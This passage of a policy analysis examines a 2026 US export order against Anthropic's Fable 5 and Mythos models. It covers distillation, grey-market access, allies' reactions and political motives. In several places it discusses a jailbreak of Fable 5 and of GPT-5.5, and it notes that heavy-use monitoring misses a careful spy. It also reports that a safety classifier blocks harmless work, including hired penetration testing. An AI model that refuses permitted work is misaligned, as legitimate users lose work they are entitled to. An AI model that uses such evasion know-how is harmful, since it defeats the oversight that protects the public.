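According to Uren, grey-market agents forge documents to pass these checks. If that fails, they travel to low-income countries and recruit real people to complete the verification in person. A ban on all foreigners is harder to evade in this respect than one that covers only China, because agents would have to recruit Americans instead, who would probably charge more and would be easier to prosecute.

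But nationality is a weak guide to intent. Suppose a model has 100 million foreign users, of whom 10,000 are hostile. A ban by nationality excludes 9,999 harmless people for every hostile one, and the hostile ones have the strongest reasons to get around it. Nationality is of some use as a signal, since a government can pressure its citizens abroad through their families at home. Still, the operators Anthropic caught in 2026 included Russian, French and Chinese speakers. A ban on Chinese users would have missed the Russian-speaking spy, and a ban on all foreigners would also have excluded the Ukrainian organisations that the spy was trying to rob.

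### The reports of Chinese access to Mythos

Officials reportedly had a more specific worry than the grey market, which was that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. On June 13, Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited one unnamed person who said the administration had acted partly because of this suspicion. It was unclear which group this was, how it had got in or how the White House knew. An Anthropic spokesperson said officials had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak and the export controls.

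Two days later, according to Herrera and Nolan's summary, the *Washington Post* reported that the government had approved 111 organisations, many of them abroad, to receive Mythos. Anthropic later told officials, the *Post* said, that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the government had asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications firm, and that it did so quickly.

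*Wired* identified the firm as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. SK Telecom denied being the firm in NewsTomato's Korean news report *미토스 수출통제 논란에 SKT 불똥…"중국 연계 통신사 아니다"* (2026), and said it used no Chinese network equipment and had received no complaint from the US government or Anthropic. Its two main domestic rivals said they had never had access to Mythos.

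SK Telecom earned about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and employed seven people there. Its ties there were once closer, and until 2009 it held about 6.6% of the state-owned carrier China Unicom. According to Tom's Hardware, the security concern was its parent, SK Group, whose affiliates have large interests in Chinese semiconductors and energy. That concern would apply equally to the chipmaker SK hynix, which belongs to the same group and received access to Mythos in the same expansion.

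The two reports may well describe the same event, so they should not count as independent evidence. A "link to China" could mean anything from a Chinese intelligence officer using the model to a parent company with factories there, and nobody has published evidence that such an officer used it. The Korean firm's access ended before June 12, so the order was not needed to stop it. Officials may still have concluded that they couldn't trust Anthropic to choose its partners. The *Post* reported that the longer list had damaged trust.

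The episode also shows that a provider can remove a known customer on request, without a rule about nationality. *Wired* reported that the White House did not threaten export controls when it made the request. That report matches Anthropic's account and contradicts what the White House told Axios.

### Copying a model through its answers

Besides using an American model, a Chinese developer may want to copy it through distillation. The developer asks the model questions, often requesting step-by-step reasoning, then discards the poor answers and trains its own model on the rest. American companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic objects to rivals doing it through false accounts, which lets them gain abilities in a fraction of the time and for a fraction of the money needed to develop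 them.

Anthropic has published several counts of such exchanges. Uren reports the count in the company's June letter to US lawmakers, and the radio station WDEZ covered the one from September. Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, make the broadest accusation in their advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

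| Accuser | Developers accused | Period | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax | Before late February 2026 | Over 16 million exchanges, about 24,000 accounts |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Alibaba | April 22 to June 5, 2026 | 28.8 million exchanges, over 25,000 accounts |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million exchanges, over 3,500 accounts |
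| NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026 | The four above, StepFun and Z.ai | Since at least late 2024 | Billions of tokens (pieces of text) |

The two counts for Alibaba overlap in time, so they can't be added together. All the figures come from parties with an interest in the result, but Anthropic is not the only company to report such copying. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and Google described similar attempts on its Gemini models. The evidence that Chinese developers have distilled American models is therefore fairly strong, but it is much less clear how much distillation has contributed to their own models.

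Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to make Kimi K3, which it released in mid-July, but he presented no evidence that Fable's answers had gone into K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). A Moonshot employee replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a new model in the 15 days after Fable came out on July 1 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

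That reply does not rule out distillation, because Fable 5 had also been on sale for three days in June, and developers can add distilled answers in the last stage of training. In September the three agencies said that Moonshot had used "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3. Anthropic's threat report also mentions one case of illicit distillation involving its Fable or Mythos models.

The agencies' advisory is not wholly reliable, however. The agencies date DeepSeek's copying of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. They also assert that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. Some researchers quoted by Shen called the accusations against Moonshot "political" and pointed out that a model's answers are not copyrighted. Whether copying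 is theft matters less for security than whether it transfers dangerous abilities. Anthropic warns that copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

The June order could do little about most of this. Uren thinks it probably prevented Chinese companies from distilling the two models, but only because nobody could use them. Anthropic kept selling its other models, and it says Alibaba's campaign lasted from May to July. Distilling Fable 5 would also have yielded limited hacking skill, because its classifiers sent flagged cybersecurity requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. A developer would mostly have gained general programming and reasoning ability, though that helps with hacking too.

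### Earlier controls on software

Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, writes that export controls on software and data have historically worked far less well than those on physical goods. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, cites governments' struggles to control encryption in the 1990s and hacking tools in the 2010s.

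In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. US law then classed strong encryption as a munition, and federal investigators spent about three years examining whether Zimmermann had broken the law. They closed the case in 1996 without bringing charges. Later that year the Clinton administration moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's more flexible controls.

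Cody attributes the change to the impossibility of containing published mathematics, but businesses also needed encryption for online commerce, and American software companies objected to losing foreign sales. The government still required licenses for many strong encryption products until 2000, when it relaxed the rules much further.

The encryption controls did help the intelligence agencies that wanted them. For years, American companies sold weakened versions of their software abroad, so much ordinary traffic stayed easy to read even though anyone determined could get PGP. In 2015, after the policy had ended, researchers showed that attackers could still force many web connections to fall back on the old export-grade encryption.

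The second case concerns the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 41 countries then coordinated their export controls. In 2013 they agreed to control the tools used to create and operate "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences to take data or change how the machine behaves. A main target was companies that sold spyware to repressive governments. When BIS proposed an American version in 2015, its broad wording also covered tools for penetration testing, in which a company hires experts to attack its own systems. Researchers feared they would need a licence to tell a colleague abroad about a flaw.

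BIS withdrew the proposal after strong opposition from researchers and industry, but later issued a narrower rule. The Wassenaar countries exempted vulnerability reports and responses to attacks in 2017, and the rule BIS issued in 2021 included a broad exception for legitimate security work.

### How far the analogy holds

Encryption software such as PGP spread despite export controls because anyone with a copy could make another. Cody argues that AI is similar, since a trained model is a file that someone can send in seconds, whereas chips are heavy and come from a few manufacturers. That is true of model weights, but Fable 5's customers never receive them. Tech Policy Press notes that many advanced models differ from software that people can download and copy. Anthropic took both models offline within five hours of receiving Lutnick's letter, which nobody could have done with PGP once people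 had copies.

A provider can also watch how people use its model. At the peak of the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or roughly 850 per account. Few individuals use a chatbot that much, so investigators can look for unusually heavy use regardless of the account holder's nationality.

Monitoring has limits too. Anthropic's June letter describes a campaign that had lasted about six weeks and produced 28.8 million exchanges. A careful spy who asked a few hundred questions would be much harder to notice, and nobody can take back the answers. Just Security also argues that a foreign adversary can benefit from a model through its public interface without obtaining the weights.

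The Wassenaar comparison is stronger. The proposed rule ran into trouble because attackers and defenders use the same tools, and the same is true of hosted models, as the argument over "fix this code" showed.

### Can a leaky control buy time?

A control can be worthwhile even if some adversaries get around it. In the last section's worked example, cutting off 20 hostile groups for four months lowered each group's monthly chance of success by 0.08 and so averted 6.4 attacks. If ten of the groups instead regain access after one month, the control averts 10 × 0.08 × 1 = 0.8 attacks by those groups and 10 × 0.08 × 4 = 3.2 by the others. The total is 4, which is more than 60% of the original benefit.

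The calculation treats all the groups as equally dangerous. But those with money, patience and government backing are likely to regain access first, so a control that can be evaded does more against amateurs than against foreign intelligence services. This is a problem for the rationale in Lutnick's letter, which cited military intelligence. Grey-market prices also suggest that the groups would regain access soon after a model returned to general sale.

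NSA, CISA and FBI believe that distillation significantly shortens the time Chinese companies need to build an advanced model and lowers their costs. If so, making distillation harder would slow those companies down even if it didn't stop them. The agencies' summary doesn't include an estimate of how many months distillation saves, which a government would need to weigh the benefit of making it harder against the drawbacks.

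### Models that anyone can download

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers publish a model's weights and lose control of it, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

Such chokepoints might lie in how companies make and use these models. A developer needs large numbers of chips to train a strong model, although smugglers can supply some of them. If it relies on distillation, it also needs continued access to a better model. Governments can also act against the developer itself. Firms generally need a licence to supply American technology to foreign companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Reuters reported in mid-June that more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, were due to go on the list, but according to Uren the administration held back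 to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

China's government has more direct power over Chinese developers than the American government does. Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) reported in July that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. Stopping a company from publishing a model would do more to keep the weights from foreign criminals than any American rule could after publication, though it would not keep them from the Chinese state.

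Once a model's weights are published, little remains to control except the computers that run it. Just Security argues that export controls on open models would probably be porous and ineffective. Tech Policy Press argues for restricting dangerous ones anyway, but quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng's objection that weights spread worldwide within minutes and a US ban would stop only legitimate American users.

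However, anyone with a copy of a very large model also needs enough hardware to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about ten Nvidia H200 chips. Many users will therefore rent a running copy from a cloud company, which can check customers and close accounts much as Anthropic does. A government can require cloud companies in its jurisdiction to do this, but a criminal can rent from a company elsewhere, and a hostile state can use its own machines.

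## What does a cut-off cost defenders, allies and American companies?

A restriction can make an attack less likely and still do more harm than good. The fifth premise of the security case is that the benefit outweighs the harm. The cut-off in June harmed security teams, allied governments and American companies. Many people described this harm, but few measured it.

### Security teams without the newest models

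On Sunday, June 14, security professionals led by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, published an open letter to Lutnick and Cairncross. Poireault (2026), in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic’s Frontier AI Models*, counted 54 signatures. The list soon grew to 126, and SC Media found that it included at least 26 current or former security chiefs and 21 chief executives. Signatories included Joe Levy, who runs the security company Sophos, and Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief responsible AI officer.

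They asked the government to lift the order and commit to an "open, scientific and transparent process" for judging AI risks. They accepted that some restrictions might be needed, but only "to the minimal extent necessary" for public safety. They mainly argued that the order took the best tools away from defenders while attackers kept improving theirs. They wrote that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind and that the Chinese government probably had stronger ones in private.

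The signatories also argued that other models were about as good at finding flaws, which weakens their case. If an attacker could use GPT-5.5 in place of Fable 5, a defender could too, and the order would have done little harm or good. Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security start-up, complained that the letter's statements "contradict each other" and pointed out that most defenders had no access to Mythos anyway. A partial answer is that an attacker needs only one usable flaw, which a weaker model may find, whereas a defender has to find nearly all of them, so a small difference in skill can matter more to the defender.

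The order probably interrupted little work. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few teams could have come to depend on it. Only a few Glasswing partners had Mythos 5, and the order did not name Mythos Preview, the model behind Glasswing's earlier finds. Any partner that still had the older model could have kept looking for flaws. In open-source code, repairs were so far behind discoveries that a short pause in finding new flaws would have delayed few patches. William Wright, who runs Closed Door Security and did not sign the letter, predicted a "huge logistical problem" for critical industries that had been given access. But he said this within three days of the order, before anyone could have counted delayed repairs.

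Some of the disruption continued after June 30 because the stricter classifier flags more harmless requests than the previous one. According to IT Brief New Zealand, Fable 5's safeguards also block work that Anthropic calls high-risk dual use, so the model may refuse to help a tester whom a company has hired to attack its own systems.

Anthropic published how often the new classifier stops Amazon's technique, but not how often it stops harmless work. Even a low rate of false alarms could waste a lot of time. To use invented numbers, if programmers sent 10 million requests a day, the new classifier wrongly flagged an extra 0.2% of them, and each false alarm took three minutes to deal with, programmers would lose 1,000 hours every day the classifier was in use. The order would not be responsible for all of the lost time, because Amazon had already told Anthropic about the technique and the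 company might have tightened its safeguards anyway.

### What allies said and what they did

Lutnick made no exception for allies. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) pointed out that Canada, France, Germany, the UK, Japan and Italy lost access even though they share intelligence with Washington. The Biden administration's control on model weights had been more lenient toward companies from friendly countries.

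Canada's government had gained access to Mythos only earlier that month, according to *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (Rieger, 2026). Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI developer Cohere, called the order a "massive wake-up call". Bracy collected similar reactions from Europe. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, said that a nation dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". The British MP Al Carns, a former armed forces minister, said that British researchers had been studying the model, companies had been testing it and hospitals had been piloting it. The American columnist Ross Douthat warned that Washington would control the "on-off switch" for economies that run on American AI (*American AI dominance is going to create new issues for sovereignty*, The Straits Times, 2026).

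Customers abroad had just lost both models in a single evening, so the dependence these speakers described is real, even though some of them had their own reasons for alarm. Cohere competes with Anthropic, and Retailleau was campaigning.

There is much less evidence that governments changed course because of the order, though it may have strengthened existing plans to depend less on American technology. The European Commission had proposed its Technological Sovereignty Package, meant to strengthen Europe's own chips, AI and cloud services, earlier in June. Canada released a national AI strategy in the week of the order that promised Canadians more choice of AI tools, but officials must have drafted it beforehand. *Wired* reported that dozens of European governments, companies and organisations were leaving American technology firms or planning to, but their fear of a "kill switch" was not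 specific to Anthropic. *The News International* wrote on June 19 that French and German intelligence agencies now partner with European companies, but a week is very little time to negotiate such arrangements.

It is less clear how Japan and South Korea responded. South Korea reportedly had an earlier warning, when Anthropic ended a South Korean telecommunications company's access to Mythos at Washington's request. Britain's AI Security Institute was testing Mythos 5 by late July, so at least one allied agency had access to the American model within weeks.

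Customers who want to leave American suppliers also need an alternative. Fortune (2026) suggested in June that foreign customers might gradually move to domestic models, but noted that China has its own while "Europe has no real answer". Foreign customers have since gained another option. A foreign ministry could now run Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that roughly matches Mythos 5 at hacking, on its own machines, where neither the US nor the Chinese government could switch it off.

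Each cut-off gives foreign customers a reason to leave the systems that American companies can monitor. If many left, the United States would lose some security as well as sales.

### Lost sales and locked-out staff

Anthropic named the June order as a business risk in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. The company told investors that similar actions could happen again and cause "significant reputational harm" whatever their outcome, according to *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report in Business Standard. Because companies can face lawsuits if they fail to warn investors of a serious risk, they warn of many things that never happen, and the warning doesn't measure what Anthropic lost.

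The direct loss of sales was probably modest. Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5, twice its price for Opus, so a customer who switched to Opus for the same work still paid Anthropic half as much. Some customers may have gone to a competitor instead.

The forecasting company FutureSearch estimated the wider damage by comparing its predictions for Anthropic before and after the order. The low and late estimates in its *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) are the pessimistic ends of ranges that FutureSearch gave an 80% chance of containing the actual outcome.

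| Forecast | Before the order | During it (June 18) | After it ended (July 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue in May 2027, middle estimate | $93 billion | $93 billion | Not updated |
| Market value 90 days after listing, middle estimate | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion | About $1.1 trillion |
| Market value 90 days after listing, low estimate | $750 billion | $627 billion | About $720 billion |
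| Listing date, middle estimate | December 20, 2026 | December 15, 2026 | November 2026 |
| Listing date, late estimate | May 2027 | April 2028 | 2027 |

FutureSearch attributed the rise in the middle estimate of market value to SpaceX's successful listing. It expected the order to hurt Anthropic mainly by giving regulators and investors a new concern, while Anthropic's other models kept selling. Anthropic priced its shares on November 18, so the long delay did not happen. The forecasts come from one company, and we can't infer from them what customers would have bought without the order.

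Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, which began the day Fable 5 came back, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. (Mowshowitz is the blogger thezvi, who proposed the bear test.) Lost trust could have contributed, but very fast growth often slows for other reasons, and Mowshowitz thinks growth probably picked up again in the fourth quarter. The company had $131 billion on hand, so losing two models for 18 days did not threaten its survival.

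The order also barred foreign employees from using their own company's products. An engineer on a work visa who had helped build Fable 5 could not lawfully send it a question. Anthropic's foreign staff regained access to Mythos 5 after two weeks and to Fable 5 after 18 days. During that time the company was training the classifier that officials wanted, and engineers normally test a safeguard by trying to get past it. If some of the people best able to do that testing were foreign, the order slowed the work needed to get it lifted.

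Anthropic's customers would have faced a similar problem if the company had restored access for Americans only. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, warned that a business could commit a deemed export if its foreign employees or contractors reached a controlled model indirectly. Suppose an American bank had an internal help tool that passed hard questions to Fable 5. The bank would have had to recognize when a foreign contractor's question was going to Fable 5 and block it, even though the contractor might not know which model the tool used.

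Some companies may now pay for a second supplier in case the government cuts off access to the first. Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer quoted by Bracy, advised businesses to plan for the loss of an AI model as they would for other disruptions. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) similarly concludes that, until Congress acts, the government can suspend developers' flagship products with little warning.

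### Promoting the exports that Commerce restricted

While one part of the Commerce Department was cutting foreigners off from American AI, another was trying to sell it to them. Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. It supports groups of companies that offer foreign buyers a complete package of hardware, data, models, cybersecurity and applications. The International Trade Administration, which runs the program, says it aims to extend American leadership and make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. In March 2026 the department's under secretary for international trade said that this leadership "depends on our ability to export our AI to allies" (US Department of Commerce, *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase*, 2026).

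Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* reports that participants in the programme get faster reviews of their export licences, priority for federal credit and help from American officials abroad. These benefits do little for a buyer who fears that the model will stop working. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios that the order showed the strategy behind the programme was "no longer relevant" to decision makers. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer thought the order "could turn out to be a one-off", and a White House spokesman defended it as part of an effort to balance innovation with national security.

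Applications closed on June 30, the day the order ended. Companies had submitted 78, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) quoted a Commerce official as saying this was three times what the department had expected. In November the department chose 33 groups, led by 19 companies including Microsoft, IBM and Palo Alto Networks. It has since renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program ("SI" stands for super intelligence).

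The number of applications is good evidence that the order did not deter American sellers, although many had probably begun preparing theirs before June 12. It is weak evidence about foreign buyers, because selection brings government support but not a contract, according to Prokerala's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). Even signed contracts would need careful interpretation, because companies might have made the same deals without the programme. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned against using the programme to approve such deals in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, published the day before the order.

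### Eighteen days against a major attack

Supporters of the order can reply that all these losses are small compared with the damage from a major cyberattack. NotPetya cost more than $10 billion, and preventing another attack like it could have justified losing access to two models for 18 days.

The reply depends on how likely such an attack was. Suppose the order cost $200 million, an invented figure. To justify that cost by preventing a $10 billion attack, the order would have had to lower the chance of one by at least two percentage points. That was possible only if the chance of someone using these models for such an attack in those 18 days was at least 2% without the order. Over a full year, that rate implies a chance of about one in three. Someone who finds that believable should think the order was worth its cost, but someone who puts the yearly chance nearer one in a hundred should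 not.

The sum leaves out effects that outlast the order. Better safeguards and earlier government testing could keep preventing attacks for months, which would raise the order's value, while false alarms and lost trust could also last for months and reduce it.

The matter is hard to settle from experience, because nobody can observe an attack that did not happen. If the chance of an attack during those 18 days was 2% without the order, there was a 98% chance that they would have passed quietly anyway, so the quiet is almost no evidence that the order worked. The costs are easier to observe, because a company can look for losses in its accounts and locked-out employees know what they could not do.

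Some of the costs are just as hard to see. A security team may never learn that Fable 5 would have found the flaw that criminals later used to break in, and a foreign government may rule out American models without telling Anthropic. Officials also have reason to overestimate the case for a cut-off, and companies to underestimate it. The public would blame officials for an attack they failed to stop but would hardly notice the sales they prevented. A company bears the full loss of each sale but only part of the damage from an attack.

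Anthropic could measure one of the hidden harms fairly easily. Security experts could review a random sample of requests the new classifier blocks and count how many were harmless. They could then run the harmless ones on both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 to see how much worse the substitute's answers were. Measuring lost trust would take longer, because Anthropic would have to track foreign contracts as they come up for renewal and ask departing customers why they left.

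## Did politics or rivalry shape the order against Anthropic?

On February 27, 2026, less than four months before Lutnick's letter, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Many people suspected that the export order was a second punishment, but Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, could not tell whether it was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery" (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

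To test whether politics or rivalry shaped the order, we can ask if officials would have sent the same letter to a company they had never quarrelled with.

### The quarrel with the Pentagon

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two bans, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei on February 24 that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

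Amodei refused. Trump issued his ban on February 27. About an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designation followed on March 3, under a law that Congress wrote to stop adversaries from sabotaging military computer systems.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On August 27 a federal judge in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She reached this conclusion by comparing officials' stated fears with their actions. Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential to national security a few days before he called it a threat. The official who wrote the risk assessment emailed Amodei about a new contract two days later, saying "I think we are very close here". He had written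 the four-page assessment after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The government also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other AI models, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

In the other case, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Neomi Rao joined the opinion, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*).

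Both rulings concern the designation, not the export order, so neither shows why Lutnick signed his letter. But if the August ruling is right, this administration had already used a security claim to punish Anthropic, which is a reason to suspect that it did so again. Anyone who finds the appeals court more persuasive has less reason for that suspicion.

### Who decided in June

The strongest personal link between the two episodes is Trump, who reportedly authorised the June restriction himself. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* does not list Hegseth among the officials on the June 12 calls.

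In March, Bessent followed the president's lead and announced that the Treasury was dropping Anthropic's products. But on April 17 he and Wiles met Amodei at the White House, which Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) described as a sign that relations were improving. In Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking called Bessent "the more reasonable actor" compared with Hegseth. So two of the officials who dealt with the jailbreak in June had worked to repair relations with Anthropic that spring, which would be surprising if they were looking for a chance to hurt the company.

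Sacks had been hostile for longer. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it exaggerated the dangers of AI to get rules that would burden its competitors. Before that he had called the company "woke" and its staff "leftists", according to Herrera and Nolan. By June he had left his White House post for an advisory council. The export order also went against his own policy. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that he had made sure the executive order of June 2 did not create a licensing system. His attacks are evidence of ill feeling around the president, but not that he took part in the decision. His denial that the Pentagon dispute played a part is weak evidence, since he would probably have denied it either way.

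Some of the ill feeling showed in June, when officials told Politico that they couldn't reach Amodei at first because he was at a wellness retreat, a claim Anthropic called "absolutely false". Another person familiar with the government's thinking said that the crux was Anthropic's "lack of seriousness" about the jailbreak. That complaint could reflect either fear of the jailbreak or a view that the company was insolent.

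### GPT-5.5, the deadline and the letter

The best argument for a political or commercial motive is that the government took no action against OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Cody calls this the biggest hypocrisy in the government's position and argues that it gave OpenAI an advantage.

An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same risk because they did not exceed Mythos's capability level. Anthropic replied that GPT-5.5 could find everything Amazon had found. But the official was referring to what each model could do without its safeguards, while Anthropic was referring to what one technique had got out of Fable 5.

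The official's answer is reasonable but doesn't fully explain the difference in treatment. In Britain's tests, GPT-5.5 had taken over the same simulated company network as Mythos Preview, though less often at first. In April, British testers had also found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a more serious kind of bypass than Amazon's, but the Commerce Department did not restrict the model. Jassy had also warned Bessent about other companies' models.

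Some of this has an innocent explanation. Anthropic had spent two months saying publicly that Mythos was too dangerous to release, and White House officials had heard Amodei compare the dangers of the company's technology to those of a nuclear bomb. Officials who believed Anthropic would have worried more about its model than about OpenAI's. White House officials told Politico they were baffled when Amodei then declined to take the model down over a known flaw.

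The 90-minute deadline, if officials did set one, is weaker evidence of motive. They would have wanted the model offline at once if they thought foreign spies might already be using the jailbreak, but they would also have given Anthropic little time if they wanted it to refuse. In February, Hegseth had allowed three days.

Lutnick's letter gave a very general reason. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Lutnick gave no evidence that any had tried. Over the next few days, officials and people close to them gave reporters other reasons. One told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government hardened its own national-security systems, which could take a few weeks. Albergotti's source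 cited the suspected Chinese access.

The explanations for the order came from several anonymous people and could all be true, though observers often suspect that none of the reasons is the real one when officials keep changing them. The explanation about hardening government systems fits worst, because the reported terms for ending the order concerned Anthropic's safeguards and cooperation, not the state of the government's computers.

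### Amazon's mixed interests

Amazon's warning set off the events of June 12, and Amazon could both lose and gain financially from them. It is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells access to Claude through its cloud service, so it loses money when Anthropic's best model goes offline. But TechSpot also describes Amazon as an AI competitor, and a competitor could benefit from Anthropic's trouble.

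Amazon's actions are hard to reconcile with a plan to harm a rival. Its researchers promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and Jassy either raised it in passing or was answering a request from the administration. Someone trying to single out Anthropic would also have had no reason to bring up every other leading developer's models. Herrera and Nolan consider it almost certain that Jassy knew of the tension between Anthropic and the administration, but they could not establish whether he expected export controls.

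Amazon's motive matters less than whether officials checked its warning, because a self-interested informant can be right. Officials say they took the warning to the NSA. Commercial rivalry would have shaped the order only if someone in government acted to help Amazon, OpenAI or another company, and nobody has published evidence of that.

### Evidence of a security motive

The NSA was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, at least one agency wanted a restriction for reasons unrelated to the June 12 calls. The NSA was well placed to judge the danger, since the California ruling cites news reports that the agency had begun using Mythos in April. TechSpot also carried a report that Mythos had cracked classified NSA systems, which would explain both the agency's alarm and the official's remark about hardening.

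The evidence has two weaknesses. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so it answers to Hegseth and is not wholly independent of the quarrel. The *Washington Post* report also relies on unnamed sources. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* points out that Amazon's executive chairman, Jeff Bezos, owns the newspaper. Reporting that officials were preparing controls anyway makes Amazon's warning look less decisive.

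If the report is right, officials wanted controls because of what Mythos could do and who was getting it, and the jailbreak gave them an occasion to act. Anthropic's narrow rebuttal of Amazon's findings would then not have addressed their main concern, and officials who presented the jailbreak as the whole reason would have left that concern out.

The partner list is better evidence. If officials had wanted to damage the company, they could have refused to let the 111 listed organisations have Mythos, or delayed the decision, but they approved the list weeks before the order. They could also have objected to Fable 5 when they reviewed it before its release, but by all accounts they didn't.

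The White House lost trust in Anthropic over the South Korean carrier that the company added later, according to heise online's *Anthropic*, which summarises a report in *Wired*. Kim (2026), in *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China*, writes that the administration considered export controls at that point. In the Pentagon case the government had also said that it did not trust Anthropic, but the judge found that this stemmed from the company's criticism of the administration. Whether or not it was fair, the distrust in June had a more specific cause, the addition of the carrier.

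Anthropic's policy on regulation slightly supports the security explanation. In its statement on the night of the order, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but it objected to how officials had acted and to their reading of the evidence. An official with no grudge could therefore have believed that the company accepted such an order in principle.

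The way the order ended also fits a security motive. Anthropic trained a classifier to block Amazon's technique, government researchers tested it, and Lutnick lifted the controls. If he had been using the order as leverage in the Pentagon dispute, he would probably have asked for a concession in that dispute, such as an end to Anthropic's lawsuits or its two restrictions on military use. The reported terms include no such concession, and the lawsuits continued.

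But the fix was partly a way to save face. The same government researchers reportedly thought the old safeguards were extremely strong too. By late June, security experts, allies and members of both parties in Congress were also criticizing the administration, so it had reasons to settle regardless of its original motive.

### The nearest thing to a control: GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the order, OpenAI had a new model ready that was roughly as good at hacking as Mythos. Altman sat beside Trump at the G7 summit in France on June 17, so OpenAI had a better relationship with the president than Anthropic did. If the quarrel explains the order against Anthropic, the government should have treated OpenAI more leniently.

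OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed it at the White House in early June. On June 24 Altman spoke to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of partners. A source said they did so because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

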